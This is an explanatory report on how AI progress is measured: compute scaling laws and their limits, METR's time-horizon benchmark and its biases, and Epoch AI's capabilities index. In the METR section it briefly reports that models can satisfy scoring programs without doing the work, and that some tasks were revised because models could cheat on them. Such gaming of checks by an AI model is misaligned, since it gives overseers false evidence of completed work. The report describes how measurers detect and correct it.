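Developers train a language model to predict the next token, and they measure its prediction error by the loss, which is low when the model gives the correct token a high probability. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that the loss falls as a power law in compute, provided that developers increase the model size and the data along with it:

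L(C) = (C0 / C)^0.05

L is the loss, C is the training compute and C0 is a constant. (C is compute here, not the capability score.) Since 10^(−0.05) is 0.89, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11%. With compute growing 5 times a year, the loss falls by 7.7% a year. A model family that starts with a loss of 3 would develop as follows:

| Year | Compute | Loss | Fall in the year |
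| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 3.00 | |
| 1 | 5 | 2.77 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 25 | 2.55 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 125 | 2.36 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 625 | 2.17 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 2.01 | 0.17 |

Compute grows more than 3,000-fold, but the loss falls in small, roughly equal steps. If compute grew linearly instead, from 1 unit to 6 in five years, the loss would fall only to 2.74, barely lower than after one year of exponential growth. Real progress is a little slower than the formula implies, because no model can predict text perfectly. Later scaling laws therefore add a constant that more compute cannot remove, and the steps shrink as the loss approaches it.

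On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same number of points, because the score depends linearly on the logarithm of compute. Compute growth of 5 times a year adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 points a year. Better algorithms add about 0.30, so the two contribute about equally to a total close to the 0.55 points a year that Ho and colleagues measured at the frontier. That yearly gain is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, two OpenAI models of 2025. Epoch AI earlier estimated that scale accounted for a larger share, about two thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade. The uncertainty about k is large enough to allow either split.

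An output can also grow exponentially but more slowly than its inputs. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, modelled research output as proportional to computing power to the power of 0.2 and the number of researchers to the power of 0.8. They took the 0.2 from the share of research organisations' output that does not go to wages, rather than fitting it to data on AI progress. With this exponent, computing power has to double five times for its contribution to double once. If computing power doubles every two years, that takes ten years, about as long as the yearly numbers of AI papers and patents took to double.

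Douglas and Verstyuk's index of machine learning benchmarks doubled much faster, every 2.5 to 3 years. They suggest that AI was taking a growing share of all computing, whereas their model had treated that share as constant. If computing for AI doubled every six months, as training compute did in Sevilla and colleagues' data, its contribution would double every 2.5 years, in line with the benchmarks.

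### How long can the inputs keep growing?

Training compute has grown since 2018 because, by Epoch AI's estimate, the largest training runs each year used 1.69 times as many chips as the year before, lasted 1.53 times as long and ran on chips 1.41 times as fast.

The length of training runs will probably reach its limit first. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a developer that starts later with better ones can overtake a very long run. Epoch AI puts the longest worthwhile run at about nine months and expects frontier models to reach it around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. Run length has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would drop from 5 times a year to about 3.6.

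Developers could make up the difference with more chips, but they also need them for other work. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. A training run of 10^27 operations, twice the size of Grok 4's, would have occupied at least 200,000 of them for months, and OpenAI also needed chips to serve its users and run experiments. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, while the electrical capacity of its data centres rose from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts.

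In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. Epoch AI's more recent figure is 3.5. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the cost of the leading AI supercomputers doubled roughly every year. Companies could keep up with these rising costs more easily than governments and universities, and their share of AI computing rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

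So far, the leading developers have been able to increase their computing power faster than the supply of chips has grown because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power was growing fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If two companies started with 20% and both grew at OpenAI's rate, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. Their growth would have to slow to the world's rate well before they reached 100%.

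Growth in the total supply of AI computing power cannot easily speed up. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Epoch AI calculates that computing power could keep quadrupling every year only if this spending more than doubled every year, which would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. More recent data suggest that the supply is already growing more slowly than in 2023. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in computing power from newly sold chips at about 2.5 times a year since 2024, compared with Epoch AI's figure of roughly 6 times for 2023.

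Electricity is a looser constraint, at least until the end of the decade. Epoch AI thinks single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts will likely be possible by 2030, enough for training runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 operations. Spreading a run over many sites could raise the limit to 2 × 10^30. If the largest run grows fivefold each year from Grok 4, it would exceed the upper limit for a single site in mid-2029 and the limit for many sites in the second half of 2030. If it grows fourfold each year, it would reach the upper single-site limit in early 2030.

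The sites now under construction suggest slower growth. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the computing power of about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips in November 2026. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, so the computing power of the largest site would grow about 2.2 times a year. At that rate, a training run confined to one site could keep growing 5 times a year only if its length also more than doubled each year, which the nine-month limit allows for a year or two at most.

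Slower growth in compute would not stop progress. Epoch AI points out that even with constant spending, the stock of chips would keep growing for years, and companies could keep looking for better algorithms. If training compute grew 2.5 times a year, as the supply of new chips does, instead of 5 times, it would add 0.15 points a year on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, down from 0.27. The contribution of algorithms might also shrink, depending on how much of it comes from scale.

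## How fast is the length of tasks AI can finish growing?

The best-known measure of what AI models can do is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which METR expects a model to succeed half the time. METR estimates that this horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019 and about every four months since 2023, and researchers who have reworked the data mostly agree. The horizons of individual models are much less certain, and a published figure can easily be off by a factor of two.

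### From tasks to a horizon

METR begins with a collection of tasks. The collection used for its estimates for most of 2026 has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar problems. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. Most are problems in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a specialist needs about eight hours to speed up a Python program by using a graphics processor. A program scores each attempt as a success or failure, so every task must have a result that software can check.

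METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can. These people average about five years of relevant experience and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. About four people attempt a typical task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times by multiplying them together and taking the nth root, where n is the number of successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. When METR has no usable human times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate.

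Next, the model attempts each task, usually six to eight times. A model can satisfy the scoring program without doing the work, so METR's staff review suspicious runs and rescore them if necessary.

Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a logistic curve to this decline:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for a task and p(t) is the model's probability of success. METR estimates h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the formula gives 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success are (h/t)^β, so if β is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds.

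Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any other success rate q:

t = h · (1/q − 1)^(1/β)

For a success rate of 80%, which METR also reports, the expression in the first brackets is 1/4.

Suppose an invented model makes 20 attempts at tasks of each of three lengths:

| Human time | Successes in 20 attempts | Success rate | Curve with h = 1 hour and β = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 16 | 80% | 80% |
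| 1 hour | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 4 | 20% | 20% |

The curve passes through all three points, so the model's 50% horizon is one hour and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. The curve also gives a 6% chance of success on a 16-hour task, a length that nobody tested. If β were 0.5, the 50% horizon would still be one hour, but the 80% horizon would be less than four minutes. Real models have fairly shallow slopes. For example, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of a little over one hour.

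Real results don't fit the curve exactly, so METR picks the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. It weights each task in a family of n related tasks by 1/√n, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To get a confidence interval, METR repeatedly resamples families, tasks and attempts from its data and checks how much the horizon changes.

### What a two-hour horizon means

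A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task by the time a person would need, not the time the model spends working. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps. They can often write a program in one go and have less to look up.

A model with a two-hour time horizon may succeed consistently at some two-hour tasks and fail consistently at others, rather than having a 50% chance at each. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same tendency across METR's data. If attempts at the same task were independent,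 about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Rerunning an AI agent on a task it has just failed therefore usually helps little.

METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer with little knowledge of the project could do in two hours. An employee who knows the code well might need much less time. A long task also has to be one connected piece of work, such as fixing a complex system in which each repair exposes another fault. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

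The horizon doesn't apply to all kinds of work. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The method barely works in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian point out that when METR tried it on video understanding, the time people needed was a poor predictor of whether an AI would succeed. METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, which involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score.

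### The estimates so far

The original paper of March 2025 used 170 tasks and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR measured newer models with the same method during 2025, and growth stayed in line with that trend. With those models included, the doubling time was 196 days (confidence interval 162 to 223).

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised another 53, mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors or models could cheat on them. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR retested 14 of its 33 models. The table shows some of the results in minutes, with confidence intervals for the new tasks.

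| Model | Released | Horizon, old tasks | Horizon, new tasks | Interval, new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

The estimates for the older models mostly fell and those for the newer ones mostly rose, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days on the old tasks to 131 on the new ones. The models had not changed, so this difference of about 20% came almost entirely from the choice of tasks and from chance. METR thinks the new tasks probably follow a slightly different pattern of difficulty. It did not retest the models from before 2023, and the doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days.

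The starting date affects the doubling time more than the choice of tasks does. If the series begins in 2024, the doubling time is 109 days on the old tasks and 89 on the new ones. METR gives no confidence interval for either figure, and only a few models set records in that period.

METR soon ran short of difficult tasks. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), a METR staff member, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she did not take the specific number literally, because the benchmark was nearly saturated. The top of the interval is more than twice the length of the longest task, so it depends on extending the curve beyond METR's data.

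On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with the warning about measurements above 16 hours. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as the last point in the series. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the data can show that its horizon is long, but not whether it is 20 hours or 60.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026 with its latest tests of public models. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than any in the original collection, and open-ended tasks that require judgment, on which models did worse. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the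 news site The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

That is a doubling time of about 110 days, just inside January's interval of 107 to 161 days. The 40-hour work week also fits the earlier trend. Going from 12 hours to 40 takes 1.7 doublings, or about seven and a half months at 131 days each. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, the trend reaches 40 hours in September, and GPT-6 Astra was available by then. The match is only approximate, because the horizon of Opus 4.6 could have been 6 or 24 hours.

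### How good are the human times?

A time horizon can only be as accurate as the human times used to calculate it. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR had measured human times for 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the other 26. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of all 228 tasks rely on a time supplied by an expert. In the November collection, most of the human times are estimates. This is probably because of cost, since timing four people on one 40-hour task takes 160 hours of skilled work, even if all four succeed.

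In March 2026, METR examined how sensitive its results were to errors like these. It compared people who had done the same task and found that 80% of individual times were within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length. For experts' estimates, the factor was about 4. Combining four successful attempts halves the error on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the factor of 3 to its square root, about 1.7.

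The errors do not cancel out for the longest tasks, because a task is more likely to be listed among the longest if its length was overestimated. Suppose ten tasks all take 8 hours, but METR's estimates for them range from 4 to 16 hours. Every 16-hour estimate is then too high. The horizons of the strongest models depend on the tasks listed as longest, so those horizons are probably too high as well.

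To estimate the size of this bias, METR added random error to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to a case with no error. The result suggests that the best models' 50% horizons should be about 30% lower, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. METR also ran a cruder test, counting every task longer than eight hours as exactly eight hours. This lowered recent horizons by only 10–15%, and some models still had horizons above eight hours, so a few greatly overestimated tasks cannot explain the high figures.

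Another bias works in the opposite direction. METR averages the times of successful attempts only, so the average is too short if slower people are more likely to give up. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. This correction may be too large, since people often failed for reasons unrelated to how long the task takes.

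### How much depends on the curve?

METR found one mistake in its fitting procedure, which until March 2026 penalized large values of β and so made every curve slightly too shallow. A shallower curve stays higher for long tasks and crosses 50% later, so the penalty overstated the strongest models' horizons. Removing it lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. The January figures in the table above predate this correction.

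The logistic curve fits very easy tasks poorly. It predicts almost certain success on them, but models occasionally fail at tasks that take a person a minute. The fit can only account for those failures by making the whole curve shallower. To measure the effect, METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the assumed results were better, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

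METR tried eleven other ways to fit the data, including simple moving averages and curves that allow for occasional careless failures. For Claude Opus 4.6, the results varied by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Most alternatives lowered recent 50% horizons, by up to 35%, and raised 80% horizons, by up to 100%. One of the simplest versions, in which all models share a single slope β, best predicted results on task families left out of the fit, so estimating a separate slope for each model apparently adds more noise than information.

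METR considers the selection of tasks the main source of uncertainty, and it can often change an estimate by a factor of two in either direction. For example, 34 of the 228 tasks are publicly available, so a developer could have trained on them by accident. Leaving them out changes most models' 50% horizons by 5–10%, but it cuts Claude Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of that drop comes from five machine learning research problems at which the model was unusually good, including one that it solved every time and its predecessor had never solved. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop just reflects how much a few tasks can change an estimate.

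Even the software that connects a model to the tasks makes some difference to the measured horizon. When METR replaced its own system with one from the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon on the same tasks rose from 122 minutes to 164, and GPT-4o's fell from 9 to 6. These shifts are well within the confidence intervals but as large as many of the gaps between successive releases.

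### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's curve is based on the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated from the data how difficulty depends on that time, using a flexible curve shared by all the models.

The relationship between a task's length and its difficulty for AI is close to a straight line, except for a nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks of 3 minutes and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A model whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart.

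The new method predicted success on unseen tasks better than METR's approach on all 12 accuracy measures Nguyen and Fithian used. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which are mainly from the GPT-4 era. The new method moved some of these models' horizons outside METR's confidence intervals. The choice of method made little difference for the strongest models.

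The steady rise on METR's chart is a rise in ability, not a product of the flat stretch. Models crossed that stretch during the years when the horizon seemed to be growing fastest, so it could have distorted the growth rate. To check, we can use the ability score that Nguyen and Fithian also calculated for each model, which does not need to be converted into minutes. After rescaling, these scores closely matched the logarithms of METR's horizons, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match). METR's assumption of a straight line smooths over the flat stretch, so its chart tracks general ability on these tasks better than it tracks minutes.

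The same result calls for caution about longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the straight line should continue for tasks that take several days. If difficulty also levelled off across a collection of very long tasks, the horizon could rise sharply with little real improvement. If difficulty rose steeply there, the horizon could stall while models kept getting better. Such a change would be hard to recognise because most of the human times are estimates.

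### Why the growth rate is more certain than the horizons

If everyone METR hired were half as fast as a typical engineer, all the human times, and therefore all the horizons, would be twice as long as they should be. On a logarithmic axis, this would move the whole line up by one doubling without changing its slope, so the doubling time would still be correct.

An error changes the slope only if it differs between short and long tasks, and even then the effect is limited because the total growth is so large. The length of tasks AI can finish grew from 3.5 minutes with GPT-4 to 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6, which is 7.7 doublings. If the short tasks were timed correctly but the long ones took half as long as METR estimated, the growth would be 6.7 doublings, and a doubling time of 131 days would become 151 days. If the long tasks took twice as long as estimated, the doubling time would become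 116 days.

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of the human times, published on 29 November 2026, confirms this. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. Ordinary uncertainty in those times widened the confidence intervals by only 14%.

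ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a typical engineer would take longer on the long tasks than the recorded times, and the horizon has grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for data on who did which task, which is needed to check this.

Another benchmark gives a similar rate. *WeirdML Time Horizons* used a different set of machine learning tasks, with human times estimated by language models, and found a doubling time of about five months from June 2023 to February 2026. It compares this with METR's seven months, but that figure covers growth since 2019. For roughly the same years as WeirdML, METR's estimates are 4.3 months on the new tasks and 5.4 on the old ones. A language model's estimate of how long any single task takes is unreliable, but as with METR's human times, an error that changes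 all the times by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time.

METR's calculation does not assume exponential growth. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR estimates the horizons without using release dates and adds the dates only when it plots the results. For models up to March 2025, METR compared an exponential trend with a straight line and with hyperbolic growth, which becomes infinite at a finite date. The exponential fitted much better than either. METR had seen no sign of growth slowing, so it did not adopt an S-curve. The 80% horizons are shorter but follow a very similar trend, so the exponential shape does not depend on the choice of 50%.

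Estimates of the doubling time since 2023, including METR's confidence interval, run from about three and a half to five and a half months, which corresponds to growth of between 4.5 and 11 times a year. METR's November figure of 3.6 months is near the fast end. The whole range is above the average growth since 2019, which is a little under 4 times a year.

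## Can many benchmarks be joined into one long series?

Researchers can join benchmarks into one series if enough models have been tested on more than one of them. For language models, this works well from 2023 onwards but poorly before that. The method can't connect language models to the chess programs and image classifiers of earlier decades.

No single test of ability covers 2000 to 2026, because a test is too hard at first and soon becomes too easy. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-2 and its weaker predecessor would both get 0% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. The reasoning models o1 and o3 would both get nearly perfect scores on WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019. Two models can be compared directly only if both took the same test and at least one scored well above 0% and well below 100%.

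METR avoids this problem by timing people on its tasks, which is expensive. Ho and colleagues' method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* needs only existing scores.

### Linking models that never took the same test

The method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% when its capability, C, equals the benchmark's difficulty, D. The slope, α, determines how quickly the score rises as capability passes that level. The odds of a right answer are e^(α(C − D)), so on any one benchmark, raising capability by a fixed amount always multiplies the odds by the same factor.

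Suppose model A took only an easy test, model C took only a hard one, and model B took both. The last column assumes that both tests have a slope of 1 and sets A's capability at 0.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20% | not taken | 0 |
| B | 80% | 20% | 2.77 |
| C | not taken | 80% | 5.55 |

On the easy test, A's odds are 1 to 4 and B's are 4 to 1, so B's are 16 times as high. On the hard test, C's odds are 16 times B's. If the two tests have equal slopes, C's odds would be 16 × 16 = 256 times A's on either test. C would then have odds of 64 to 1 on the easy test, a score of 98.5%, and A would have odds of 1 to 64 on the hard test, a score of 1.5%. The capability scale is logarithmic, so each 16-fold difference in odds is a difference of 2.77, the natural logarithm of 16.

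These four scores aren't enough to tell whether the slopes are equal. If the hard test had twice the slope of the easy one, C's lead over B would be half as large. Scoring another model on both tests would give the ratio of the slopes, because its score gap from B on each test is proportional to that test's slope.

Ho and colleagues did this with 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, which covered about a fifth of all possible pairs of model and benchmark. They dropped models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. They then adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so it has no built-in tendency to show progress.

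The formula predicted scores fairly well on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, where the average R² was 0.81. The capabilities also predicted the logarithm of METR's time horizon with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to data that Epoch AI keeps updating. It combined 41 benchmarks in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Google DeepMind funded the original paper, and some DeepMind researchers co-wrote it, but Epoch AI has full rights over the index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a newer way of fitting the formula, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. A model now qualifies only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, where scores are most informative about ability.

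### Why 130 and 150?

Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty in the example would leave the predicted scores unchanged, because only the difference between the two matters. Multiplying them all by seven and dividing the slopes by seven would also leave the scores unchanged. Someone therefore has to choose the scale's zero and unit. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the ECI, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. If models A and B in the example were those two, model C would score 170.

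Ratios have no meaning on such a scale, as with temperatures in Celsius, so a model at 174 isn't 34% more capable than one at 130. The scores of the two anchor models have no uncertainty, so the interval around any other model's score describes the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

A gain of one ECI point changes the odds of success by different amounts on different benchmarks, because each benchmark has its own slope. In chess, by contrast, a lead of 400 Elo points always means odds of 10 to 1. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of machine learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. The frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, and a gain of that size triples the odds of success on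 WeirdML and multiplies them by 19 on ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* disputes that any such scale exists yet. It treats the ECI and the time horizon as the same picture with a transformed vertical axis, and argues that neither really measures capability. One of Ho and colleagues' own checks gives this argument some support. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the scores about as well as their S-curve. Equal steps in capability multiply the odds by equal factors under the S-curve and add equal numbers of percentage points under the straight line, and the data don't favour either meaning of an equal step.

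### The leading scores since GPT-4

The table shows some of the models that led the index when they came out, based on Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. For each score, the last two columns show the result that the formula predicts on each of two benchmarks.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval | Predicted on ARC-AGI | Predicted on WeirdML |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 | 2% | 18% |
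| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed | 4% | 23% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed | 72% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 | 88% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 97% | 79% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 97% | 80% |

ARC-AGI barely distinguished GPT-4 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and by the spring of 2026 the best models were close to its maximum score. The index keeps rising because other benchmarks measure improvement when ARC-AGI does not.

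GPT-4 led for eleven and a half months, until Claude 3 Opus passed it by 0.3 points in February 2024. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls this a record run. Later leads were often too small to be certain. On 1 September 2026, four models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored between 161 and 162.5, with uncertainty intervals about six points wide. Those intervals are too wide to tell which model was best, but the 36-point rise since GPT-4 is far larger than the uncertainty.

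OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then took the lead with 166, according to *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee). Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 put Claude Fable 5.2 at a record 174, with GPT-6 Astra second at 169. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record within days.

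A score of 174 is high even for this trend. Extending the trend line from the September data to mid-November gives 168, with a 90% interval for the next leading model of about 164 to 174. But Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if its own results don't. GPT-6 Astra's score rose by three points between the two reports. If other recent models' scores rose similarly, the trend line would be higher and a score of 174 would be less exceptional.

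### Which tests count

The index depends on which benchmarks go into it. Ho and colleagues think their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Of the five benchmarks that Epoch AI ran itself for the paper, three were mathematics tests and one was a programming test. The method also has no natural way to weight benchmarks. If someone split a benchmark into two similar halves, it would count twice, even though the questions were the same.

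Epoch AI says it looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. Ho and colleagues checked how much the selection matters by dropping benchmarks at random 100 times. The median growth rate was 0.54 capability units a year, almost the same as the 0.55 from the full set, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. This suggests that the trend doesn't depend on any single benchmark. The check can't reveal a bias that most of the benchmarks share, such as a shortage of tasks that resemble ordinary office work.

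Rankings are more sensitive to the selection of tests. Epoch AI placed GPT-6 Astra two points above Claude Fable 5.1 and four above the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The testing company Artificial Analysis builds its own index from different tests. Its *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put GPT-6 Astra level with GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Claude Fable 5.1. The two indexes have different units, but they also rank the models in a different order.

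Scores also depend on how a benchmark is run. According to EconoTimes (2026), the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, a later version of ARC-AGI, measured GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with its standard software and 99.9% with another set-up. The benchmark can still measure better models with the standard software, but has almost no room left to do so with the other set-up. Many of the scores in Ho and colleagues' data came from outside sources, which generally didn't use the same software for every model.

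Developers may also publish only their best results. Epoch AI acknowledges that relying on developers' reports alone could bias the index, so it adds its own tests and results from independent leaderboards, which appear even when a model does poorly.

### Leaked questions and training toward the test

Much of the text that language models learn from comes from the web, where the questions and answers of many benchmarks are freely available. A model trained on them may reproduce an answer without being able to solve a similar new problem. Keeping the questions secret helps prevent this, and Ho and colleagues used results from a private set of FrontierMath problems.

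In a joint fit, a leak can distort the scores of models that never saw the leaked questions. Suppose that model B in the earlier example had seen part of the easy test and scored 90% instead of 80%. Its odds would be 36 times A's instead of 16 times. With A and B fixed at 130 and 150, those 20 points would now represent a larger ratio of odds, and C would fall from 170 to about 165, even though C had seen no leaked questions. Real models have more scores and many more links between them, so any single leak has less effect.

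A developer can also train a model for a benchmark without seeing the benchmark's questions, by giving the model many problems of the same kind. The model does get better at those problems, but its score overstates its general ability.

Ho and colleagues looked for this by comparing nine benchmarks on which developers had published their own models' results with ten on which they had not, all released since 2024. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the nine, equal to two to three months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences of that size, so the result is not clear evidence of training toward the tests. But with so few benchmarks, the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect. It would also miss training that raised scores on both groups.

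Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for certain benchmarks, so the index may overrate some models. It sees some evidence that this is more common with open-weight models, whose parameters are public. The index may therefore make these models look closer to the frontier than they are.

Training toward the tests makes the measured growth too fast only if developers have done it more and more over time. A constant bias would leave the growth rate unchanged, as with the errors in METR's human times.

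### One number for uneven abilities

Giving each model a single capability assumes that a model that is better at mathematics is also better at programming, reading and everything else. This is roughly true, which is why the formula fits, but the exceptions follow a pattern. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham in which two components explained most of the variation in benchmark scores. One was close to general capability, and Burnham called the other "Claudiness" after the typical profile of Anthropic's Claude models, which are strong at programming but weaker at vision and mathematics.

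Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, with a record 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found this pattern in most generations of Claude, though the gap in mathematics may be narrowing.

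These separate indices can't show which field is improving faster. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales each one to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. If mathematics had improved twice as fast as software engineering since 2024, their indices would still rise at the same overall pace.

*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single capability with four, which shows differences that a single score for each model would hide. It also places groups of people on the same scales. By its estimates, models have passed every group on scientific knowledge and reasoning. On "fluid intelligence", they have probably passed average people but not human experts.

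### How far back does the series go?

The standard index starts in 2023. A critic commenting on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the launch announcement on the forum LessWrong, called this a mistake. The critic argued that extending the series backwards through older, saturated benchmarks would show whether the method can extend it forwards once today's benchmarks are saturated. Epoch AI later extended the series back to December 2021, but urged caution with any estimate from before 2023.

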